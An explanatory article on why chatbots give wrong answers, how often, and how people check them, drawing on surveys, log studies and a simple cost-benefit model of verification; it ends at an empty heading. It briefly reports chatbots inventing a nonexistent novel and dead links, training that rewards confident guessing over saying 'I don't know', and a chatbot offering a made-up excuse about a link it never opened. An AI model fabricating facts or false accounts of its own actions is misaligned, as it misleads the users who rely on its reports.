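# How people handle doubtful AI answers: asking for sources, having the model check, and what this shows about trust

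## Why an AI answer can be doubtful and what counts as checking it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions fluently, but some of what they write is false. People who use them learn this sooner or later, and respond by asking for sources, giving the chatbot a document to work from, asking it to review its own answer, or checking elsewhere. Researchers have studied these habits, which raise the question of whether users have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the chatbot is. Answering that question requires knowing where wrong answers come from, how common they are and how much a check can add.

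### How a model produces an answer

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers make the model in two stages. In pretraining, the program processes an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal settings until the text it generates statistically resembles that writing. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions and follow instructions, often by rewarding the outputs that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Neither stage produces a list of facts for the program to look up, so it generates correct dates and invented ones by the same process.

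Researchers call a language model's statement a hallucination when it reads as plausible but is false or has no basis in any source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

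Their explanation compares writing statements with the easier job of sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random. Use the model as a sorter by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. An error that gets past the sorter is also one that the model is liable to output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in a model's output must be at least about twice the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. (The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the pile. The bound also assumes that plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining.)

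Correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name or career indicates their birthday, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if all its training text was accurate.

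The same reasoning explains why fluent wording is no sign of truth. Sentences that give someone's date of birth are common in the training text, so a model reproduces their grammar, tone and level of detail almost perfectly, even though the date itself may have appeared once or never. A sentence with the wrong date therefore reads as well as one with the right date. Readers tend to miss this, perhaps because people who write fluently and precisely often do know their subject. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, review earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy regardless of accuracy.

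Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the remaining 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the older model first. Training also rewards confidence because human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

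Developers can change this, and some have. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 test of recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures what share of a model's responses that were not correct were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the share was 4%.

Many products now add a web search. Popular Science describes three stages, in which the software interprets the question, retrieves pages that seem relevant, and writes a response from them, usually with links to some of the pages. The software can misread the question, retrieve a page that is false or out of date, or combine good pages wrongly. Search supplies facts that the training text lacked, but a language model still writes the response, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search. On an ordinary results page, a person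 can see at once that little exists on a subject, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer anyway.

### How often answers are wrong

How often a chatbot is wrong depends heavily on the question and the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested a group of chatbots for 14 days on 150 factual questions a day about that day's news. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about one question in 22, and GPT-5 on about one in seven.

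A second measurement concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi, an AI company, ran the SimpleQA questions through Google Search for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, about 91% of the overviews gave the right answer in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3, up from 85% the previous October, when they ran on Gemini 2. Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and contains mistakes. The first objection is fair, since the questions are harder than most searches. But the 91% may also overstate the overviews' accuracy, because it covers only the fact asked for and not the rest of the overview.

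A chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a test on news and everyday consumer questions that marked a response as inaccurate if it contained even one verifiable factual error. About 30% of all responses did, and about 9% of ChatGPT's. Longer answers have more places to go wrong, so a chatbot's error rate per response can be higher than its error rate per fact. Questions about civic information seem to be harder still. In *CIVI* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of 4,097 questions correctly, and on a subset of 150 that people also answered, it scored 15 points lower than they did.

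Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, and error rates are falling. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, in real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same set of conversations. Users had flagged those conversations as containing errors, so the result can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate an error rate for ordinary use. For factual questions in early 2026, one wrong answer in ten is a reasonable round figure, though the rate is probably lower for the best current models on easy questions and higher for any model on obscure ones.

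Some wrong answers look normal because they used to be true or are true somewhere else. Fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also outdated policies and figures presented as current, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.

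### Trust, reliance and verification

An outdated tax rate is a good example of a doubtful AI answer. Which?, the British consumer organization, asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common money questions. When asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. Suppose a woman in Leeds has sold some shares at a profit, asks a chatbot what rate she will pay, and gets the old rate in a tidy list of steps.

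Her *trust* is her expectation that the figure is right. Her *reliance* is acting on it by putting that much money aside for the bill and spending the rest. *Verification* is any step she takes to find out whether the figure is correct before she relies on it, such as opening the government's page on the tax. If she acts on the old rate, that is *overreliance*. If the chatbot had given the current rate and she had rejected it, that would have been *underreliance*.

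A person's trust in an answer often doesn't match whether she uses it or checks it. She may doubt a figure for her tax return and use it anyway because the return is due at midnight. She may feel sure of the figure and still look it up because a mistake would be expensive. If she asked only out of curiosity, leaving the answer unchecked is sensible at almost any level of trust. So whether a person checks an answer doesn't by itself show how much she trusts it.

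In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either believing an answer or being willing to rely on it. One of the 192 people whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70 to 80% trust for information that has to be correct. Lower stakes don't make an answer more likely to be right, so this person seems to be describing willingness to rely on the answer more than belief in it.

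### Where a check gets its evidence

The checks open to the woman in Leeds differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. The easiest is a self-check, in which she asks the same chatbot whether it is sure. Its evidence is whatever the model learned in training plus the conversation so far. A self-check can catch an error that is visible in the text, such as a sum that does not add up. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested how well models find factual errors and suggests that they find many of those that the surrounding text gives away, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams, where the unit should clearly be kilograms. The surrounding text does not give away an old tax rate, because the number is plausible, and many older web pages give the same rate.

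She could instead do a second-model check by pasting the answer into a different chatbot, or into a new conversation with the same one. This check draws on another model's training, or at least on a reading without the earlier conversation. It adds more when the two models differ more. In the Which? test, someone who checked Copilot's rate with Google could have had an outdated rate confirmed.

A third option is to give the model a text to work from. She copies in the current government guidance and asks for an answer based only on that. This is called grounding. The evidence comes from the document, so the quality of the answer depends on whether the document is correct and up to date, and on how well the model reads it. A chatbot with web search does something similar, except that the software picks the text.

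Last, she can do an external check, which doesn't involve the model, by reading the official page herself or calling an accountant. In other fields, external checks include running the program, taking the measurement or trying the recipe.

Two common habits are hard to classify. In a source request, the user asks the model where a claim comes from. This becomes an external check once the user opens the source, but reading the reply alone brings in no outside evidence. In an assumption check, the user asks the same model or another one to find and test what an answer takes for granted. Which? found that the chatbots tended to give American information unless the question made clear that the person was in the UK. Asking about hidden assumptions might reveal this problem where asking "are you sure?" would not.

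### What a passed check is worth

A check is useful to the extent that right answers pass it and wrong answers fail. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right before any check, *s* the share of right answers that pass, and *f* the share of wrong answers that also pass. The chance that an answer is right, given that it passed, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

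If *p* = 0.9, then 900 of 1,000 answers are right and 100 are wrong. If *s* = 0.95, 855 of the right answers pass the check. The share of passing answers that are right then depends on how many of the 100 wrong answers also pass.

| | Check passes 80% of wrong answers | Check passes 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 80 | 10 |
| Chance of being right after a pass | 855/935, about 91% | 855/865, about 99% |
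| Chance of being right after a fail | 45/65, about 69% | 45/135, about 33% |

The inputs only illustrate the arithmetic. The 0.9 is close to the AI Overviews result, but the other numbers do not describe any particular check.

If a person starts out 90% sure of an answer, a pass on the first check should raise that only to 91%, though having checked may feel much more reassuring. A failure also means little, since an answer that fails is still more likely right than wrong. If wrong answers passed as often as right ones, a pass would provide no information.

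The value of *f* is high when the check is not independent of the answer and goes wrong in the same places. Suppose that the chatbot gave the old tax rate because most of its training text was written before the change. A self-check draws on the same text, so it may miss the error for the same reason. The government's page may also contain mistakes, but they would be unrelated to the chatbot's training text, so the page would show the same wrong rate only by coincidence.

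Repeating a check has the same problem. If the 80 wrong answers passed because of a gap in the model's training, all 80 will probably pass again, and confidence will stay at about 91% however many times the user asks. If the second check is instead a different one that passes 10% of wrong answers, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, about 8 of the 80 will remain alongside 812 right answers, and confidence will rise to 99%.

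One model can still be used to check another. Oumi did this at scale, using AI judges to mark the overviews. Because the judges also make mistakes, Oumi had a person check a small sample by hand and count the errors. On 25 accurate overviews, the judge that looked for unsupported claims produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of how far to trust the judge. Someone who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" has no such count and usually has to guess at *f*.

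## What people do when they doubt an answer, and how often

Researchers have studied how people handle doubtful answers by watching them work, reading their conversation logs and surveying them. Each method reveals different checks. An observer can see a user leave the chat to search a library catalogue, but can watch only a few people at a time. Conversation logs cover thousands of users but contain only what those users typed. A survey can represent a whole country if people remember what they do and report it honestly.

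### Watching people check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Eleven were doctoral students and five were postdocs, in fields from law to game studies, and most used ChatGPT. Each spent 30 minutes thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding or summarising papers, and then had a short interview. Participants knew the study was about looking for information but learned only at the end that it was about verification, so they had no special reason to check more than usual.

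Most of the participants' checks involved sources. When a reply gave no reference for a claim, some participants asked the AI for one, which could fail badly, and others went straight to Google or Google Scholar. To test whether a source existed, they pasted the reference into a search engine or looked for it in a digital library. To judge its authority, they looked at who wrote it and where it was published. They discarded blogs and Wikipedia, and one participant passed over a paper because the journal did not seem highly ranked. Another looked up authors in DBLP, a directory of computer science publications, to see what else they had published and where they worked.

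The most common strategy was to open the source and check whether it supported the claim, since even a real paper in a good journal may not. This was slow. One postdoc searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase ChatGPT had used, and found nothing until she removed the word "theory". Similar searches failed for others because the chatbot had reworded the passage or because they could not remember its exact words. Checking outside the chat could also mislead people. One participant who did not want systematic reviews followed a link to Consensus, an academic search tool, and discarded a paper because a label there wrongly described it as a systematic review.

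Participants also tried to resolve their doubts within the chat, some by asking a narrower question. One asked whether a paper contained a particular word and got what she needed. Another asked Copilot why it had described an example as a deductive inference, still found it unclear after the reply, and went back to a paper they already knew.

Others compared the reply with their own prompt. Replies often opened by restating the question, which made the rest look relevant, and participants noticed only on reading further that the content was off topic. One participant asked about a particular impairment and saw it named at the top of the reply, but the results below were about blind people. Participants tended to reread their prompts first, assuming that the mistake was theirs. Comparing a reply with the prompt can show that it answers the wrong question, but not whether it is true.

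A few participants turned to another model. One ran two chatbots side by side throughout the session, and another remarked that Gemini and ChatGPT had given partly the same answer. Some did not trust a chatbot's description of a paper, so they downloaded the paper and uploaded it to ChatPDF, a tool that answers questions about a document. The participant who ran two chatbots also distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated a worked example in a programming environment.

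Participants who noticed a problem did not always check the answer. Six pointed out inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary had GPT-4 in place of GPT-4V, the model the paper had used, and carried on because the difference did not affect what she wanted to know. Six put off checking until they came to use the information in their research. Nine said they did not trust these tools, although they used them. What prompted participants to check varied with the task, its importance and how much they knew about the subject.

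A 30-minute session cannot show whether the postponed checks happened. Visani Scozzi and colleagues add that people rarely say so when they quickly decide not to check, so even an observer misses most of those decisions. The participants were also academics, who are probably more careful with sources than most people. The study is good evidence of the range of strategies, but 16 people are too few to show how common each one is.

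### What users type when an answer is wrong

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, looked for conversations in which users challenged a chatbot's answers. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million that users of a free ChatGPT interface agreed to share between April 2023 and April 2024. Excluding programming help, Erdal found 24 English conversations in which a user treated both an answer and the chatbot's next attempt as wrong. The thesis analyses six of them turn by turn.

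The simplest response was to correct the chatbot. One user who had asked about the asteroid Perdix wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Others tested the chatbot by asking for something they already knew. One user who had been arguing with it about a hymn told it to give the lyrics. Some asked why it had gone wrong, including the Perdix user, who followed up with "did you hallucinate?" Others complained, including a user whose words became the thesis's title after they got three dead links to a laptop maker's support page.

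Correcting and testing an answer both draw on evidence from outside the model, namely what the user already knows. After short corrections failed to fix an account of a Canadian court case, one user pasted in about 175 words from an authoritative source, which gave the model a text to base its next answer on. Asking why the error happened adds no evidence, because a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply and generates a plausible reason instead. In the laptop exchange, the chatbot said the link might have changed since it last looked, although it had never opened the link.

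Erdal chose these conversations because the trouble persisted, so they don't show how common each response to doubt is. They leave out users who never noticed an error or who noticed one and left.

For *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university over an academic year, a total of 10,536 messages. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the full set. Much of what the students did after a bad answer was *repair*, meaning they worked to get a usable answer from the chatbot. They overrode its choices, rejected an answer flatly and restated the question, or insisted on their own version ("i said its A, so say that"). In a long chemical engineering problem, one student noticed that the derivation had left out the density and supplied the correct equation.

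A student who types "that's wrong" is repairing an answer they already believe is wrong, while verification, such as typing "are you sure", is usually an attempt to find out. The word "wrong" appears in 80 messages and "are you sure" in 6. Counting set phrases misses doubt that students put in other words, but Ammari and colleagues also found trust calibration and verification, as they define them, in only 7 of the 36 students. Students rarely went from fixing one answer to questioning whether the chatbot was reliable at all.

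Students sometimes questioned an answer in the chat after checking it elsewhere. One asked "are you sure" about a pattern because it had given low accuracy, so the student had evidently tried it first. For programming questions, the natural check was to run the code, but this appears in the chat log only if the student reported the result.

People may also have had doubts that they never raised in the chat. A student looking for recent young-adult fiction got a detailed synopsis of "Floodlight", a novel that does not exist, with a publication date after the model's knowledge cutoff. The student asked where to find it, was told to try bookstores and libraries, asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues saw conversations end the same way after other citations the chatbot could not back up, and interpreted this as tacit distrust. That is plausible, but the log would look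 the same if the student had believed the answer and gone to the library.

The students were volunteers from one university, and some of their chats were with models whose training data ended in September 2021. Students may behave differently with current models, which make fewer mistakes and can often search the web.

### How often checks appear in conversations

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) gives rates from a much larger set of logs, 9,830 conversations with Claude from 20 to 26 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify each conversation by whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours, three of which concern judging Claude's answers. The table gives the share of conversations that contained each of those three, with separate figures for conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

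| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that did not hold up | 15.8% | 13% | 16.2% |
| Identified context that Claude might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21% |

Users visibly checked a fact in fewer than one in eleven conversations. They questioned Claude's reasoning nearly twice as often and pointed out missing context even more often, perhaps because they can do either without leaving the chat.

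All three behaviours were rarer when Claude produced an artifact, and fact-checking had the largest relative drop, about 40%. Users gave more direction in these conversations, for example by stating their goal or specifying a format, but did less to evaluate the result. Anthropic suggests that a product that looks finished may discourage questions, or that factual precision may matter less in work such as designing an interface. Users may also test the product elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The logs don't record those checks, so they can't show whether users checked less overall.

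In 30% of conversations, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them. Anthropic recommends instructions such as asking Claude to push back on wrong assumptions or to say what it is uncertain about. Asking for pushback amounts to requesting an assumption check in advance. But the 30% also includes other instructions about how to work, so users probably invite criticism in well under 30% of conversations.

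Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they built on earlier replies and refined the work, and in 3.2% of the rest. A longer conversation offers more chances to question something, so this difference does not necessarily mean that refining an answer makes people more critical.

The rates depend on which conversations Anthropic counted. It screened out greetings, test messages and idle chat, and kept conversations with several exchanges. Someone who asks one question and leaves has no chance to query the reply, so the rate across all use is probably lower than 8.7%. But the sample also includes conversations with little or nothing to fact-check, such as requests to polish the tone of a letter, so the rate among conversations that contain a claim worth checking is probably higher.

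Logs also don't record what users do outside the chat. A user may compare an answer with what they already know, open a source in another tab or ask a colleague, and the conversation will look the same as if they had accepted the answer. Anthropic's logs can't capture 13 of the 24 behaviours in the framework it used. Researchers can ask about some of these in interviews, such as Anthropic's of September 2026.

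### What people say they do

Some people respond to doubt by not using chatbots, which leaves no log. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Of those who did not, 45% said a major reason was that they did not trust chatbots to provide accurate information, which is about 23% of all adults. Pew's published questions do not cover whether users check answers, so evidence on that has to come from surveys with a narrower subject or a less neutral sponsor.

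The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports how often people in 27 countries and territories click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so, but just 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. That share was highest in South Korea, at 56%, compared with 26% in Denmark.

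Chatbot users click through to sources to learn more as well as to check answers. Of those who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% wanted to verify facts and 43% to check the source, both higher than for people who click through from search engines or social media. If habitual clickers have the same reasons as occasional ones, fewer than one in five chatbot news users often open a source to verify something. A third of chatbot news users said they ask the chatbot itself how reliable a news source is.

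People report similar habits with the AI answers in search engines. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, many respondents said they verify such answers, especially on health or politics. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, 33% of those who had seen an AI answer said they always or often click on links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

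The most detailed figures on checking in general come from *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American and British consumers by F-Secure, which sells security products. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 29.9% said they check answers regularly, 34.6% sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. When they check, 76.8% search online, 53.5% rely on their own knowledge and about one in five ask the same chatbot again. The main obstacles were having no reliable source to check against (37.5%) and an answer that already seemed good enough (34.4%).

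F-Secure also found that 24.7% of people who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks regularly check the answers, compared with 36.8% of people who use them only for certain tasks. The survey can't show whether wide use makes people less careful or whether less careful people are more willing to use chatbots for everything.

Other surveys give lower figures. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (Clear Spark Digital, 2026), a press release, reports that only 17% consistently check answers, based on the company's own survey of 2,127 adults. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Ipsos ran that study for an association of publishers, which has an interest in showing that chatbots take away readers. In Yun and Bickmore's (2025) survey, 12 of the 63 people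 who had got health information from chatbots (19%) had cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. With only 63 people, the true rate could easily be between 11% and 30%.

### Why surveys show more checking than logs

In F-Secure's survey, about 65% of users say they check AI answers at least sometimes, while Anthropic found fact-checking in 8.7% of conversations. People probably exaggerate how often they check, but the gap would be large even if everyone answered truthfully.

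The share of people who say in a survey that they check facts can be much higher than the share of logged conversations that contain a check. Suppose that every user checks a fact in 8.7% of their conversations, at random. After 20 conversations each, about 84% of users (1 − 0.913²⁰) would have checked at least once and could say that they sometimes check, even though more than nine in ten conversations contain no check.

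Most of the checking that people report also happens outside the chat, where logs can't record it. Online searches leave no trace in the conversation, and neither does checking an answer against one's own knowledge, unless the user then corrects the chatbot. The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched did much of their checking in Google Scholar and in the papers themselves, so their chat logs alone would have made them look far less careful than they were. Logs most reliably record requests for the chatbot to check its own answer, which add the least new evidence. A low rate of checking in chat logs is therefore compatible with careful checking elsewhere.

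The wording of the question also matters. In one company's survey, 17% of respondents said they "consistently" check answers, while 30% in another company's survey said they do so "regularly". The samples differed too, but respondents have to decide for themselves what such words mean, and someone who checks one answer in five could reasonably choose either "regularly" or "sometimes".

Some people probably still exaggerate how often they check. The Reuters Institute warns that faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer can distort its figures on clicking. That wish may distort answers about checking in general even more, because 89.5% of F-Secure's respondents said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Those who rarely check would have to admit neglecting it.

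People may also describe a rule they intend to follow. One of the academics said of information he would use in his work, "I go for the verification", but he was among the six who put off checking until later. If he never checks, he may still tell a survey that he does. Measuring this error would require asking people how often they check and then recording what they do on their screens, inside and outside the chat, and none of these surveys did that.

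## When people decide to check, and how a missed error changes their habits

Most chatbot answers turn out to be right, and someone who checked every one would lose much of the time the chatbot saves. Leaving an answer unchecked can therefore be sensible, depending on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how good the available check is.

### When a check is worth its cost

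As before, let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking. (Since *f* was the share of wrong answers that pass a check, *d* is 1 − *f*.) A person who doesn't check loses (1 − *p*)·*L* on average. A person who checks pays *c* every time and still loses *L* when the check misses an error, which comes to *c* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *d*)·*L*. The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, or

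(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose the woman in Leeds thinks there is a 90% chance that the chatbot's tax rate is right. Looking it up would catch a wrong rate 80% of the time, and if she missed a mistake, she would spend an hour on letters and phone calls. Looking it up would therefore save her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, so she should do it if it takes less time than that. Each row of the table after the first changes one of her numbers.

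| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* in minutes | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.9 | 0.8 | 60 | 4.8 minutes |
| The answer is more likely to be right | 0.98 | 0.8 | 60 | about 1 minute |
| The check catches few errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 60 | 1.2 minutes |
| A mistake hardly matters | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 24 seconds |
| A mistake costs a working day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 480 | 38 minutes |

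The rule leaves out false alarms. If 5% of right answers fail the check, as in the earlier example, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out, they add 0.45 minutes per check on average (0.9 × 0.05 × 10). That lowers the limit from 4.8 minutes to about 4.4.

The same reasoning helps in choosing between checks. Suppose asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes half a minute and catches 20% of errors, while reading the official page takes four minutes and catches 90%. Reading the page takes 3.5 minutes longer but saves another 4.2 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.7 × 60), so it is the better choice. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this comparison for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A check there removes only the errors an agent receives, not the ones it makes later. Similarly, looking up the tax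 rate won't stop the woman from multiplying by it wrongly.

Few researchers have measured *c*, but Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, timed 18 regular chatbot users as they checked statements in long answers. When a simple label showed how well supported each sentence probably was, participants took about 1.3 minutes to choose a way of checking a statement and 3.5 minutes to carry out the check and record the result, or 4.8 minutes in total. At that pace, checking all 20 statements in a long answer would take over an hour and a half, though an ordinary check is probably quicker because participants also had to write down their reasons.

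How hard it is to check an answer also depends on the setting and on the form of the answer. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can quickly look up a fact or ask for an explanation, while people who use AI advice in other settings often have no independent way to check it before they must decide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI suggestions helped people when the suggestions made the right answer easy to verify, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. Suggestions did not help when verifying them took more effort than reaching an answer unaided.

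A person can also ignore the chatbot and work out the answer alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this choice and shows that a rational person may accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate. Suppose someone would be right 95% of the time after five minutes' work, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a mistake wastes an hour. Including time lost to mistakes, working alone takes 8 minutes on average (5 + 0.05 × 60), while accepting the AI's answer takes 6 (0.1 × 60). The paper treats this as overreliance and proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently. The bonus makes sense for an employer, who is harmed by the mistakes while the employee saves the effort. But if the same person does the work and loses the time to mistakes, they are better off accepting the answer in this example.

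Checking can also benefit other people. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a theoretical population whose writing becomes training text for later models. People who check an answer before repeating it keep errors out of that text. If checking is sufficiently easier than finding things out from scratch, the population settles into a stable mix of people who check and people who simply ask. Someone who considers only their own loss from an error may check less than would be best for everyone.

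### What people say guides the choice

Many people describe their own checking in terms close to the rule. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 respondents who used language models, 38% said they always verify what the models tell them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter of the respondents said that whether they verify depends on the consequences of a mistake. One said they were more likely to verify an answer when an error would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge it themselves and when it seemed illogical. The harm is *L*, and the other two conditions affect how sure a person can be that the answer is right.

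The 38% is probably too high, because some respondents who said they always verify also said they accept the chatbot's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the figures may not hold for the general public.

Several respondents relied on intuition. One wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." This takes almost no effort and catches answers that look odd. But many hallucinations don't look odd, so people who check only when they feel doubt will leave them unchecked.

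The effort involved in checking affects how people check as well as whether they do. Before the timed test, Mei and colleagues had 12 daily users read long answers and mark whatever they doubted. For names, dates and numbers, participants usually searched the web because it was quick. When an explanation was vague or used unfamiliar terms, they tended to ask the model to clarify. When they doubted a whole passage, they asked for a new version, compared the passage with another model's answer or discarded it. They left some doubts unchecked if little depended on them. Vague claims are hard to look up, so participants often checked them by asking the model, which brings in no outside evidence.

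The rule leaves out another option, which is to discard a doubtful answer. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a person who reads AI-generated content and accepts, verifies or discards each item, depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the person has left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stakes are 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple everyday explanations. These are the designers' assumptions, so the simulation can't show how real people choose. But the limit on effort is realistic, because someone who has already checked four answers may skip the fifth even if it deserves a check.

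A deadline has a similar effect because it makes each minute more valuable. For *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, Zhou (2026) interviewed 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two schools in southwest China about using AI for science. Seventeen said they checked answers against outside sources, usually starting with the textbook. They were more careful with material for the college entrance exam than with homework the teacher would barely look at. But several skipped the check when work was due the next day. One put question marks beside unchecked parts to return to later, but usually forgot. Some of the academics who put off checking in the observation study may have forgotten too.

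### How expertise limits checking

In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 129 people who had signed up for courses at Claude Academy, its training site. An interviewer program powered by Claude asked them to describe recent work and how they had checked it. About half (51%) described an external check, such as comparing the output with a source document, their own data or another person's judgment. Anthropic also counted asking another AI as an external check, so the share who checked against something other than an AI may be smaller. One in ten of the people who described an external check combined several independent ones. People tested code and compared research with its sources, while for writing they relied on their own knowledge and a careful read by a colleague.

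Lack of expertise was the most common obstacle to checking among the 62 participants who named one, although Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. Some people without technical training had let Claude lead them through building software and could not tell good code from bad. On a five-point scale, participants rated their confidence at 3.9 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete.

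A lack of expertise mainly lowers *d*. Suppose an expert who reads an answer closely catches 80% of errors and a beginner catches 20%. In the tax example, the reading is worth 4.8 minutes to the expert and 1.2 to the beginner, even though the answer is equally likely to be wrong. The beginner needs a different check or more knowledge. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's recommendations. That took time at first but should make later checks more effective.

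The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at using AI. About two-thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, and a similar share had used it for at least six months. Only 94 of the 129 participants completed the interview. A language model sorted the answers into themes, and a person reviewed at least 10% of each theme. Anthropic describes the results as a catalogue of practices and makes no claim about how common they are among AI users.

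### Some people always check and others never do

Experiments can record what people do instead of relying on what they remember. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was wrong on three. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

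Eighty-two people opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some but not others, although 115 described themselves as checking under certain conditions. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because all six were general-knowledge questions worth the same reward, so a person who checks according to the stakes had little reason to treat them differently.

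Participants were no more likely to look outside AI tools when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to do so if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they had high trust in chatbots. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterward, so the task may have affected it.

A correct answer earned ten pence, about half a minute's pay at the study's hourly rate. Hardly any check was worth making for the money alone, so the people who checked all six answers must have had other reasons, such as habit or wanting to do the task properly. The study is therefore better evidence of what people tend to do when little is at stake than of how they would treat a medical or financial answer.

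Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate, partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading answer in the search results. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

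### How hedges, uncertainty marks and tone affect checking

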